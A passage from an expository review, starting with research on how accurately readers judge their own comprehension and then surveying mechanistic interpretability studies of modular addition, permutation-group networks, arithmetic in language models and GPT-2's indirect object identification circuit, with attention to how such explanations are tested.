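Participants judged their performance much more accurately after they had answered a question. The gamma between their confidence in an answer and its correctness was 0.42 for music and 0.36 for physics. This also counts against the idea that the test was too crude, because the same true-or-false answers produced both results. But when participants predicted how they would do on a second question about the same text, gamma fell back to 0.06 and 0.02. In an earlier experiment, Glenberg and Epstein found that answering one question improved predictions about the next. They suggest the results differed because the earlier texts covered many subjects, which made it harder for participants to rely on self-classification.

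The experiment also found little evidence that some people are consistently good judges of their own understanding. Participants' gammas on the first and second days had a correlation of −0.03, although their average confidence was stable, with a correlation of 0.84. A gamma from 16 true-or-false questions is noisy, so the experiment could have missed small lasting differences between people.

The best-known conclusion from Glenberg and Epstein's study is that expertise makes people worse at judging their understanding. On the physics texts, their equation predicts a gamma of 0.32 for someone with no physics courses and 0.02 for someone with the average number, about two and a half. Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) point out in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* that the original analysis did not test whether this decline was distinguishable from zero. It showed only that physics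 courses were related differently to accuracy on physics texts and on music texts. Music courses had no comparable effect.

Jee and colleagues then ran a modified replication about baseball with 98 students. They asked five short-answer questions per text instead of one true-or-false question, and measured baseball knowledge with a 45-item quiz. Relative accuracy on the baseball texts averaged 0.18, which is close to normal. Its correlation with baseball knowledge was −0.08, which could easily be due to chance. The more knowledgeable students had slightly better absolute accuracy. As a group, the students were underconfident, predicting 2.5 correct answers out of five and getting 3.1.

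The evidence that experts judge their reading worse than novices do is weak. The evidence for the opposite claim isn't strong either, because a third of the students in the replication scored five or less on the quiz and few scored near the top. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis, found that better learners had slightly lower relative accuracy, apparently because they remembered many items they had expected to forget. But it covered memory for separate items rather than understanding of texts. Glenberg and Epstein's finding is more secure. They found that knowing a field well doesn't by itself tell people which texts in it they have understood. Similarly, if an interpretability researcher reads two papers about circuits, general confidence in the subject gives them no reason to think they understood one better than the other.

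### What makes the judgements more accurate

The most striking improvements came when people wrote something from memory before rating their understanding. Participants read all the texts, then went back through the titles and wrote either a summary of each text or a few keywords that captured its main idea. Engelen and colleagues report that writing keywords after this delay raised gamma from 0.27 to about 0.70 in an experiment with adults. The share of pairs in the right order therefore rose from about 64% to 85%. In sixth-graders, the same technique brought gamma to about 0.40.

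The delay matters because memory for wording and detail fades faster than memory for what a text means. Someone who writes a summary immediately can draw on sentences they have just read, so finding it easy is weak evidence that they understood the text. After a delay, they have to rebuild the argument, and they notice if they can't. Anderson and Thiede's 2008 analysis of students' summaries supports this. Students who wrote immediately tended to judge their understanding by how well they could reproduce details, while those who wrote later tended to judge it by how well they could describe the main ideas.

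In a 2005 study by Thiede and colleagues, though, accuracy didn't improve when people merely postponed their ratings, thought about the texts, or read keywords that somebody else had chosen. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* later reported a null result consistent with this. Some participants silently recalled each text for about 20 seconds, which left no written record that could expose gaps, and then gave a delayed rating. Their gamma averaged 0.21, compared with 0.16 for those who gave a delayed rating without recalling first, and the difference was not significant.

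The average gains across many experiments look smaller than those in the most successful ones. In 26 comparisons of various techniques using inference questions, the average correlation was 0.14 without a technique and 0.41 with one. The standardised difference (similar to Cohen's d) was 0.46, and adjusting for unpublished null results lowers it only to 0.41. Delayed summaries, keywords and diagrams helped university students about twice as much as schoolchildren (0.62 against 0.31). Engelen and colleagues found no benefit from keywords or summaries in primary school pupils, possibly because young children write down unimportant facts. Rereading had a modest average effect, and at least two studies found no effect.

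Self-explanation, in which readers explain to themselves as they read how each piece of information fits with the rest, has a mixed record of improving readers' judgments of their own understanding. Of two experiments that tested it alone, the first found a clear improvement and the second a small decline. The two used similar students, texts and procedures, so nobody has a good explanation for the conflict. In the second, self-explaining made students slightly less likely to base their ratings on understanding, perhaps because reading and explaining at once left them too little attention for judging. Studies that combined self-explanation with a second reading found more consistent benefits.

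These results are compatible with the finding that people rate their understanding of a device lower after explaining it, because lowering every rating equally leaves relative accuracy unchanged. A technique that helps people rank texts by how well they understood them may leave them just as overconfident, though few of the experiments on delayed writing measured overconfidence. Delayed summaries and keywords improved people's judgement of their understanding but had practically no effect on their test scores.

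The simplest technique, telling readers what kind of test to expect, also has the largest average effect. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, told one group that the test would require inferences and gave them sample questions about practice texts. They told a second group to expect questions about details, and a third only that there would be a test. All three groups then took both kinds of test. In the second and third groups, readers' ratings of their own understanding predicted their scores on the detail test better than their scores on the inference test. In the group that expected inferences, the reverse was true. The instruction worked even when it came after the reading, so it must have changed how people judged their understanding rather than how they read.

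Few experiments have tested this technique, and its lead over the others could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that readers misjudge their understanding partly because they misunderstand the question. Without guidance, they take "how well did you understand this?" to mean roughly "how much of it do you remember?", and they answer that question more accurately than the one the researcher meant. The same ambiguity applies to a paper about a circuit. A reader may feel sure they understood it because they could repeat which attention head copies what, but be much less sure if asked what the network would do with that head removed.

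## Small arithmetic networks that were explained several times

Explanations of small networks that do arithmetic are the easiest to check, because mathematicians understand the task completely and researchers can try every possible input. Several groups have explained the same few networks, and their explanations differ.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. A 12-hour clock does this with p = 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest. It took about 10,000 passes through the data to get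 nearly all of the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues concluded from the weights that the network adds numbers as angles:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle with the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
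2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

On a clock with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so their coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, so a small error could make the network choose one of them. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap. At that frequency, the right answer also scores 1, but 12 and 2 score −0.87. Over both frequencies, the right answer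 totals 2 and the best wrong answer totals 1. The network with p = 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablations, measuring the network's loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and keeping only the rest made the network worse than random guessing. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas of sines and cosines, the loss rose by 3%.

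The network probably could not have passed these tests without using the five frequencies. However, the ablations are better evidence of which quantities the network uses than of how it computes them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues treated the layer of neurons as a black box, without explaining how it produces the terms that the algorithm needs. Yet Nanda and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm.

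### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and noticed that it depends on multiplying sines and cosines. A transformer can do this with attention, because the amount of attention depends on the input and scales whatever the head copies. They therefore trained a network with constant attention and p = 59. It still learned to add and still arranged the numbers in circles.

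Zhong and colleagues call its method the Pizza algorithm. The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is on a line through the centre at 15°, half the angle of the right answer, 1. The midpoints between 12 and 1 and between 6 and 7 are on the same line, and these pairs also add up to 1. Each answer has its own line, so knowing which line the midpoint is on is enough to determine the answer. The network can do this using absolute values, which neurons compute easily. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which doubles the angle of the line and gives the same result at both ends.

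The method works badly when the midpoint is near the centre of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the pairs have different sums. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which falls to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with constant attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between a and b, while in the ordinary network it did not. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%. So a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit well, and a good fit is convincing only when compared with the fit of a rival formula. Nanda and colleagues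 reported that their formula explained 95% of the variance in their own network's outputs, but they had no rival formula to compare it with.

Networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm as Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention. But only 34% of their one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of their deeper ones, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Zhong and colleagues set a strict threshold for circles and varied the architecture.

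McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza both carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which you can identify a number from its remainders for several divisors with no common factors. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. All the numbers that leave the same remainder for a given divisor form a coset, such as 3, 10, 17 and so on for 7.

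A prime number such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the clock example, frequency 1 narrows 10 + 3 to roughly 12, 1 or 2, and frequency 5 narrows it to 8, 1 or 6, so 1 is the only number in both sets.

They tested this on networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, a wave in a plus a wave in b closely matched the input to nearly every neuron. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew with the logarithm of p, which is about the number their theory requires. Their description is probably right, partly because they claim less. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that the underlying circuits may be very different. They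 also can't explain why some networks learn so few frequencies, and ask whether they and everyone before them have missed something.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further, concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice. They examined the signals entering the neuron layer in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For a given frequency, these signals formed the same flat disc in both networks, which is what simply adding the two points would produce. If this is right, Zhong and colleagues correctly described the Pizza network, but the original Clock account is wrong about the step that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained.

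However, Zhong and colleagues had also found that their typical Clock and Pizza networks behave differently. They measured how often a small change to *a* affects the output in the same way as a small change to *b*. The Pizza network scored 99% and the Clock network 33%. The shared disc doesn't explain this difference by itself, so whether the two networks run the same algorithm depends partly on how much variation one allows within a single algorithm. None of this work has overturned the circles and frequencies that Nanda and colleagues reported.

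### Combining permutations

Modular addition is a special case of a more general task, combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a single operation from the set, and every operation has an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. The permutation group is called S5, and the order in which its operations are done can change the result.

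In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two operations and output the single operation that has the same effect as both together. They explained the networks with representations, which assign each operation a matrix (a square grid of numbers) so that multiplying two operations' matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into representations with smaller matrices. The character of an operation is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of its matrix, and it is largest for the operation that changes nothing.

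On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and takes the character. If c is right, its inverse undoes a and b, so the character is at its maximum. For the rotations of a clock hand, the matrices consist of sines and cosines and the character is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

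The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two irreducible representations of S5. The sign representation records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained almost all of the variance in the network's input weights and 85% of the variance in its outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the product of the standard matrices for a and b, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that correspond to a or b alone did not change the loss. They concluded that all of their networks, trained on seven different groups, use this algorithm.

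They were wrong, though, to expect networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices. S5 has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and the networks learned one much more often than the other.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. Their account relies on subgroups, which are parts of a group that are groups themselves. For example, the permutations that leave item 5 in place form a subgroup of S5. Following each of these with the same extra permutation gives a coset. If the extra permutation swaps places 2 and 5, the coset contains all the permutations that move item 5 to place 2. They found that most neurons receive nearly the same value from every permutation in a coset.

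They explain how this could solve the task. Suppose a neuron helps determine whether two permutations, applied in turn, move the item in place 1 to place 5. The neuron receives one number for the place where the first permutation puts the item, and another for the place from which the second permutation fills place 5. If these places are the same, the numbers are opposites, such as 4 and −4, so they cancel exactly when the item ends up in place 5. If the neuron is active, the item must have gone somewhere else. Enough neurons of this kind, covering all 25 combinations of item and place, can rule out every permutation except the right one.

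Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5. When they removed every neuron that didn't follow the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the networks. A neuron that follows the pattern loses information, because its output is zero both when its two inputs cancel and when their sum is negative. Replacing negative sums with their absolute values should therefore help, and it reduced the average loss by a factor of about five million.

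They also showed why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. The character in the standard representation is one less than the number of items that the combined permutation ab and the candidate c put in the same place. So a network that only counts how many cosets ab and c share will produce scores that rise and fall with the character, without multiplying matrices. Values that are constant on the right cosets also tend to line up with one or a few irreducible representations, so the weights look as if they contain those representations. Stander and colleagues could not find the lookup tables of matrices or the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They wrote that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", but also that they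 had completely reverse engineered the network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both groups had observed something real but missed how their observations fit together. In these networks, applying any matrix of a representation to a certain small set of vectors only rearranges them. Wu and colleagues call this set a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) stands for the representation. For the standard representation of S5, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each permutation rearranges them just as it rearranges the five items.

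The values that a neuron receives depend on where a permutation moves one of these arrows. Chughtai and colleagues observed that these values come from the matrices of a representation. Stander and colleagues observed that the values are the same for all permutations in a coset, which here means all permutations that move the arrow to the same place. Wu and colleagues prove that any values with both properties must depend on an arrow in this way.

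Their account explains why networks learn one 4 × 4 representation more often than another, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of arrows. The smallest ρ-set for the more common representation has five arrows and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the less common one has ten and needs 100.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be right, and the effects were in the same direction. Stander's intervention results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account.

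### From an explanation to a proof

Wu and colleagues needed a test that an incomplete explanation would fail. They took a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to networks that pick the largest of several numbers. The method uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage.

Anyone can find the exact accuracy of these networks by running them on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but this takes no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, just as someone who knows that a pattern repeats doesn't need to check every repetition. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that does the following:

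1. It builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a minimum for the idealised network's lead, which is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong answer.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible reduction. The real network must get these right.

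If the correct answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the real network could reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network's answer is certainly correct. If the possible reduction is 6, the proof fails for that pair of inputs, even if the real network gets it right. A wrong explanation can produce a low guarantee but not a false one, because the program always compares the explanation with the real weights.

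The ρ-set account shortens the proof. If it is correct, the idealised network has the same lead for every pair, so the program has to calculate it only once. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while checking every pair took 2.20 seconds, and the advantage grows with the size of the group.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together, since either is easy to achieve alone. A complete list of a network's answers is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* makes a similar objection to part of Zhong's analysis, which went through all the inputs without compressing the description. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% is trivial. A short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy is much harder to get, because the explanation must describe regularities that exist in the weights.

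The table shows the results for 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5.

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks with no known departure from it | 91.7% |

Under the coset account, the idealised networks had a lead, but they could have differed from the real networks by far more than that lead, so the account gave no useful guarantee. The representation account didn't give one either. These results don't refute either account, since both may be true but incomplete. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions about the coset account may have been needlessly pessimistic.

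The 50.4% for the ρ-set account is an average over two groups. The proof guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks where the proof failed depart from their account, for example because some pairs of arrows have no neuron. The 91.7% is somewhat inflated, because they looked for departures after seeing which proofs had failed. They claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. This claim is much better calibrated than "completely", and they could make it because the method gave a separate result for each network.

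The method may not work for much larger networks. Even in one-layer networks that pick the largest number, small errors with no apparent structure added up and made short proofs difficult.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else, and researchers cannot check all of their possible inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as what they call a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10, for example, records the last digit.

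In their main test, activation patching, they replaced GPT-J's internal activity for one of the numbers with the activity the helix formula predicts for another number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer that number would give. The score rose by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activity and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt, the middle layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

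Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, mainly because the helix for the sum has a strong effect. The evidence that the models use circles is good, but it doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza algorithm, which also produces a point on the circle for the sum and differs only in how it computes that point.

Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models and reached a different conclusion. As *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, they concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. A neuron might become active when one of the numbers or the result is in a certain range, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular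 number. Each pattern favours some answers, and the right answer usually gets the most support.

A third kind of account is that models look up memorised results, for example that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Lookup and calculation can be steps of the same process. In Chughtai's account of the small networks, the input weights are a lookup table, and the network starts its calculation from the values it looks up there.

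The trigonometric and heuristic accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 needs information that repeats every ten numbers, which the circle with period 10 supplies. A neuron that responds to results between 50 and 60 could use the straight line and the circle with period 100. The helix may therefore describe the information in the model, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with it. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activity harmed addition about as much as removing all the activity at that point, but this would also happen if the heuristic neurons read from the helix.

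The accounts do conflict over whether the neurons together carry out a general method. The models' mistakes are the best evidence to examine, because heuristics should fail in predictable ways when they disagree. Sasaki and colleagues examined mistakes on a different task, in which models decided which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. When the quantities were nearly equal, the true difference explained only 2% of the variance in one model's preferences, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. In their patching experiments, Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums that GPT-J got right, to reduce noise. This left out the sums it gets wrong, about a fifth of the total, which could best distinguish the two accounts.

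Both accounts might also be true of different parts of the same model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues from a range of interpretability findings that language models generally produce their answers through parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability, and that several combinations of these can be enough for one task. This is plausible for addition, but it would also make any two explanations too easy to reconcile. To support it, researchers would have to disable each proposed mechanism separately and show that the model gets different sums wrong in each case.

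## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2

Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and the circuit they described has become the most studied in any language model.

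GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues measured its performance with logits, the scores a network gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

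### How the circuit works

The proposed algorithm has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues attribute it to 26 of the 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven types:

1. Two *previous token heads* act on the word after the first "John" (here "and") and store there the information that "John" came just before.
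2. Three *duplicate token heads* act on the second "John". They attend to the first one and pass on its position.
3. Four *induction heads* also act on the second "John", but attend to the word after the first one, where the previous token heads left their information. They supply the same signal by another route.
4. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) act on the last word, "to". They read the signal at the second "John" and steer the name mover heads away from John.
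5. Three *name mover heads* act on "to" as well. They attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to most, which is now Mary.
6. Two *negative name mover heads* do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the network from being confidently wrong.
7. Eight *backup name mover heads* do little until somebody ablates the name movers, and then copy the name instead.

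Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal one head sends to one destination with the signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept the heads where this hurt the model's performance most. They also tested some of the heads' roles separately. For example, they calculated what a name mover would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

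They also split the S-inhibition heads' signal into two parts, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. Reversing both parts changed the logit difference between Mary and John from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network now favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary. Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the identity gave 1.77. The network therefore relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is.

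### Three tests of the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the full network's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's. To measure F(C), they ablated every head outside the circuit by fixing it at its average activity over sentences with three different names. These averages preserve the grammar but contain no information about which name is repeated.

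*Faithfulness* requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full network's score, F(M). The full network scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the full network to score similarly after both lose any set of the circuit's heads. "Interpretability in the Wild" found only small gaps between the two scores when it removed random sets of heads or every head of one type. But when it searched for the most damaging sets, it found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's original score.

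*Minimality* requires every head to matter in at least one condition. Each head passed a test in which a set of other heads, chosen for that head, was removed first. Removing the head itself then changed the score by at least 1% of the full network's score.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the proposed circuit. It did worse on completeness in tests that removed random sets of heads or whole types of head, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A faithfulness score can't show that a circuit includes everything the network uses.

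Wang and colleagues reported all of this and listed other gaps. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they skipped some checks of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also left the layers of neurons between the attention layers running in every test of the circuit. Ablating all of these layers except the first made the network prefer the wrong name, so the account leaves out something essential that the neurons do.

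### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup heads, made up for the loss. Some of these began to copy the right name, and one of the negative name movers switched from lowering that name's score to raising it.

In the intact network, the name movers contribute more to the answer than any other heads, but this ablation makes them appear to hardly matter. The ablation measures what the network can do without a part, which may be quite different from what the part normally does.

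Wang and colleagues suggested that this self-repair was caused by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) then found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

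Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a researcher ablates a part. In their account, the later parts respond to the earlier signal all the time, according to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is missing and −1 is reversed. Suppose a head contributes 1 on its own and has a γ of −0.8. In the intact network its total contribution is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and after an ablation that sets λ to 0 it is 1. The head follows the same rule in both cases, although the increase makes it look like a backup that switches on after the ablation.

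They tested this mainly on true-or-false questions in four models, where 68 of 81 later parts followed such a line. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with a negative γ. This is a good explanation of why compensation appears so quickly and so widely. However, ten heads are few, and the tests don't rule out other smooth curves. The rule also means a standard ablation sets λ to whatever value the data happen to give, so two ablations of the same head can produce different amounts of apparent repair.

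### How the score depends on the test

The 87% also depends on seemingly minor technical choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven published studies of this kind and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
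| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activity from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore which word positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when calculating the replacement activity | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name John first | Higher than for sentences that name Mary first |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

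The last change is only in the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average of 2 is 89% of the network's average of 2.25. But the circuit recovers 75% of the network's difference on the first sentence and 200% on the second, and those percentages average 137.5%.

The first change matters most. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections at the specified positions tests their claim more closely, and the median score was then well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit outperforms the full network, so it is not a faithful copy. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident.

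*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of another of these choices. On a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full network scores 1, the same 26 heads scored 0.956 with average activity and 0.644 with activity from a single other sentence.

Miller and colleagues point out that the type of ablation partly defines the task, so neither procedure is simply wrong. Setting the other heads to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also says which task the circuit had to perform.

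Miller and colleagues also found that the score varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that these extremes are mostly harmless, because the score divides by the size of the network's own effect, so a small discrepancy becomes a huge percentage when the network hardly prefers either name. This explains the outliers better than it explains the variation among ordinary sentences, where the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

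### Sentences on which the algorithm should fail

If the network uses the three-step algorithm, it should fail when both names appear twice, because the algorithm would discard both and have nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part about John giving something away. The network's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the increase.

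The prediction was tested with a good control, but it was right only about the direction of the effect. The network still chose the right name more than three-quarters of the time, which an algorithm that discards both names cannot explain.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) ran the circuit alone on sentences of this kind, on which it should have done badly.

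| Sentences | Full network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit did far better than the network because the test setup revealed the correct answer. Only John appears twice in the original sentences, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". Testing the circuit means ablating every path outside it, so these heads detect that John is repeated but not that Mary is. The S-inhibition heads therefore always suppress John, which is always correct.

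Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject. In the full network, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The original sentences couldn't reveal this problem because they mention "Mary" only once.

They then searched for the circuits that the network uses on these sentences. Both circuits contained the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 new connections for each extra "Mary". They recovered about 77% of the network's performance. So the heads function similarly on the new sentences, but they receive conflicting signals to suppress both names. The order of the names seems to help resolve this conflict. One previous token head mostly attends to whichever name came first, and the network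 performs better when that name is Mary.

### The network's mistakes

A circuit that explains how a network behaves should also reproduce the network's mistakes. Average scores hardly test this for IOI, because mistakes are rare. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. When they replaced the activity of the heads outside Wang's circuit with average activity, the circuit agreed with the network on 99.5% of the sentences the network got right, but on only 15.2% of its mistakes. Circuits found by three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes.

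Near-ties partly explain the gap, since a small discrepancy can change the answer. But the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close to a tie.

They then looked for what was missing and added 63 head-position pairs to Wang's circuit. Each pair is one head acting at one place in the sentence. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the network got wrong. The share of these mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Adding random pairs of the same kind never reproduced more than 41.3% of the mistakes.

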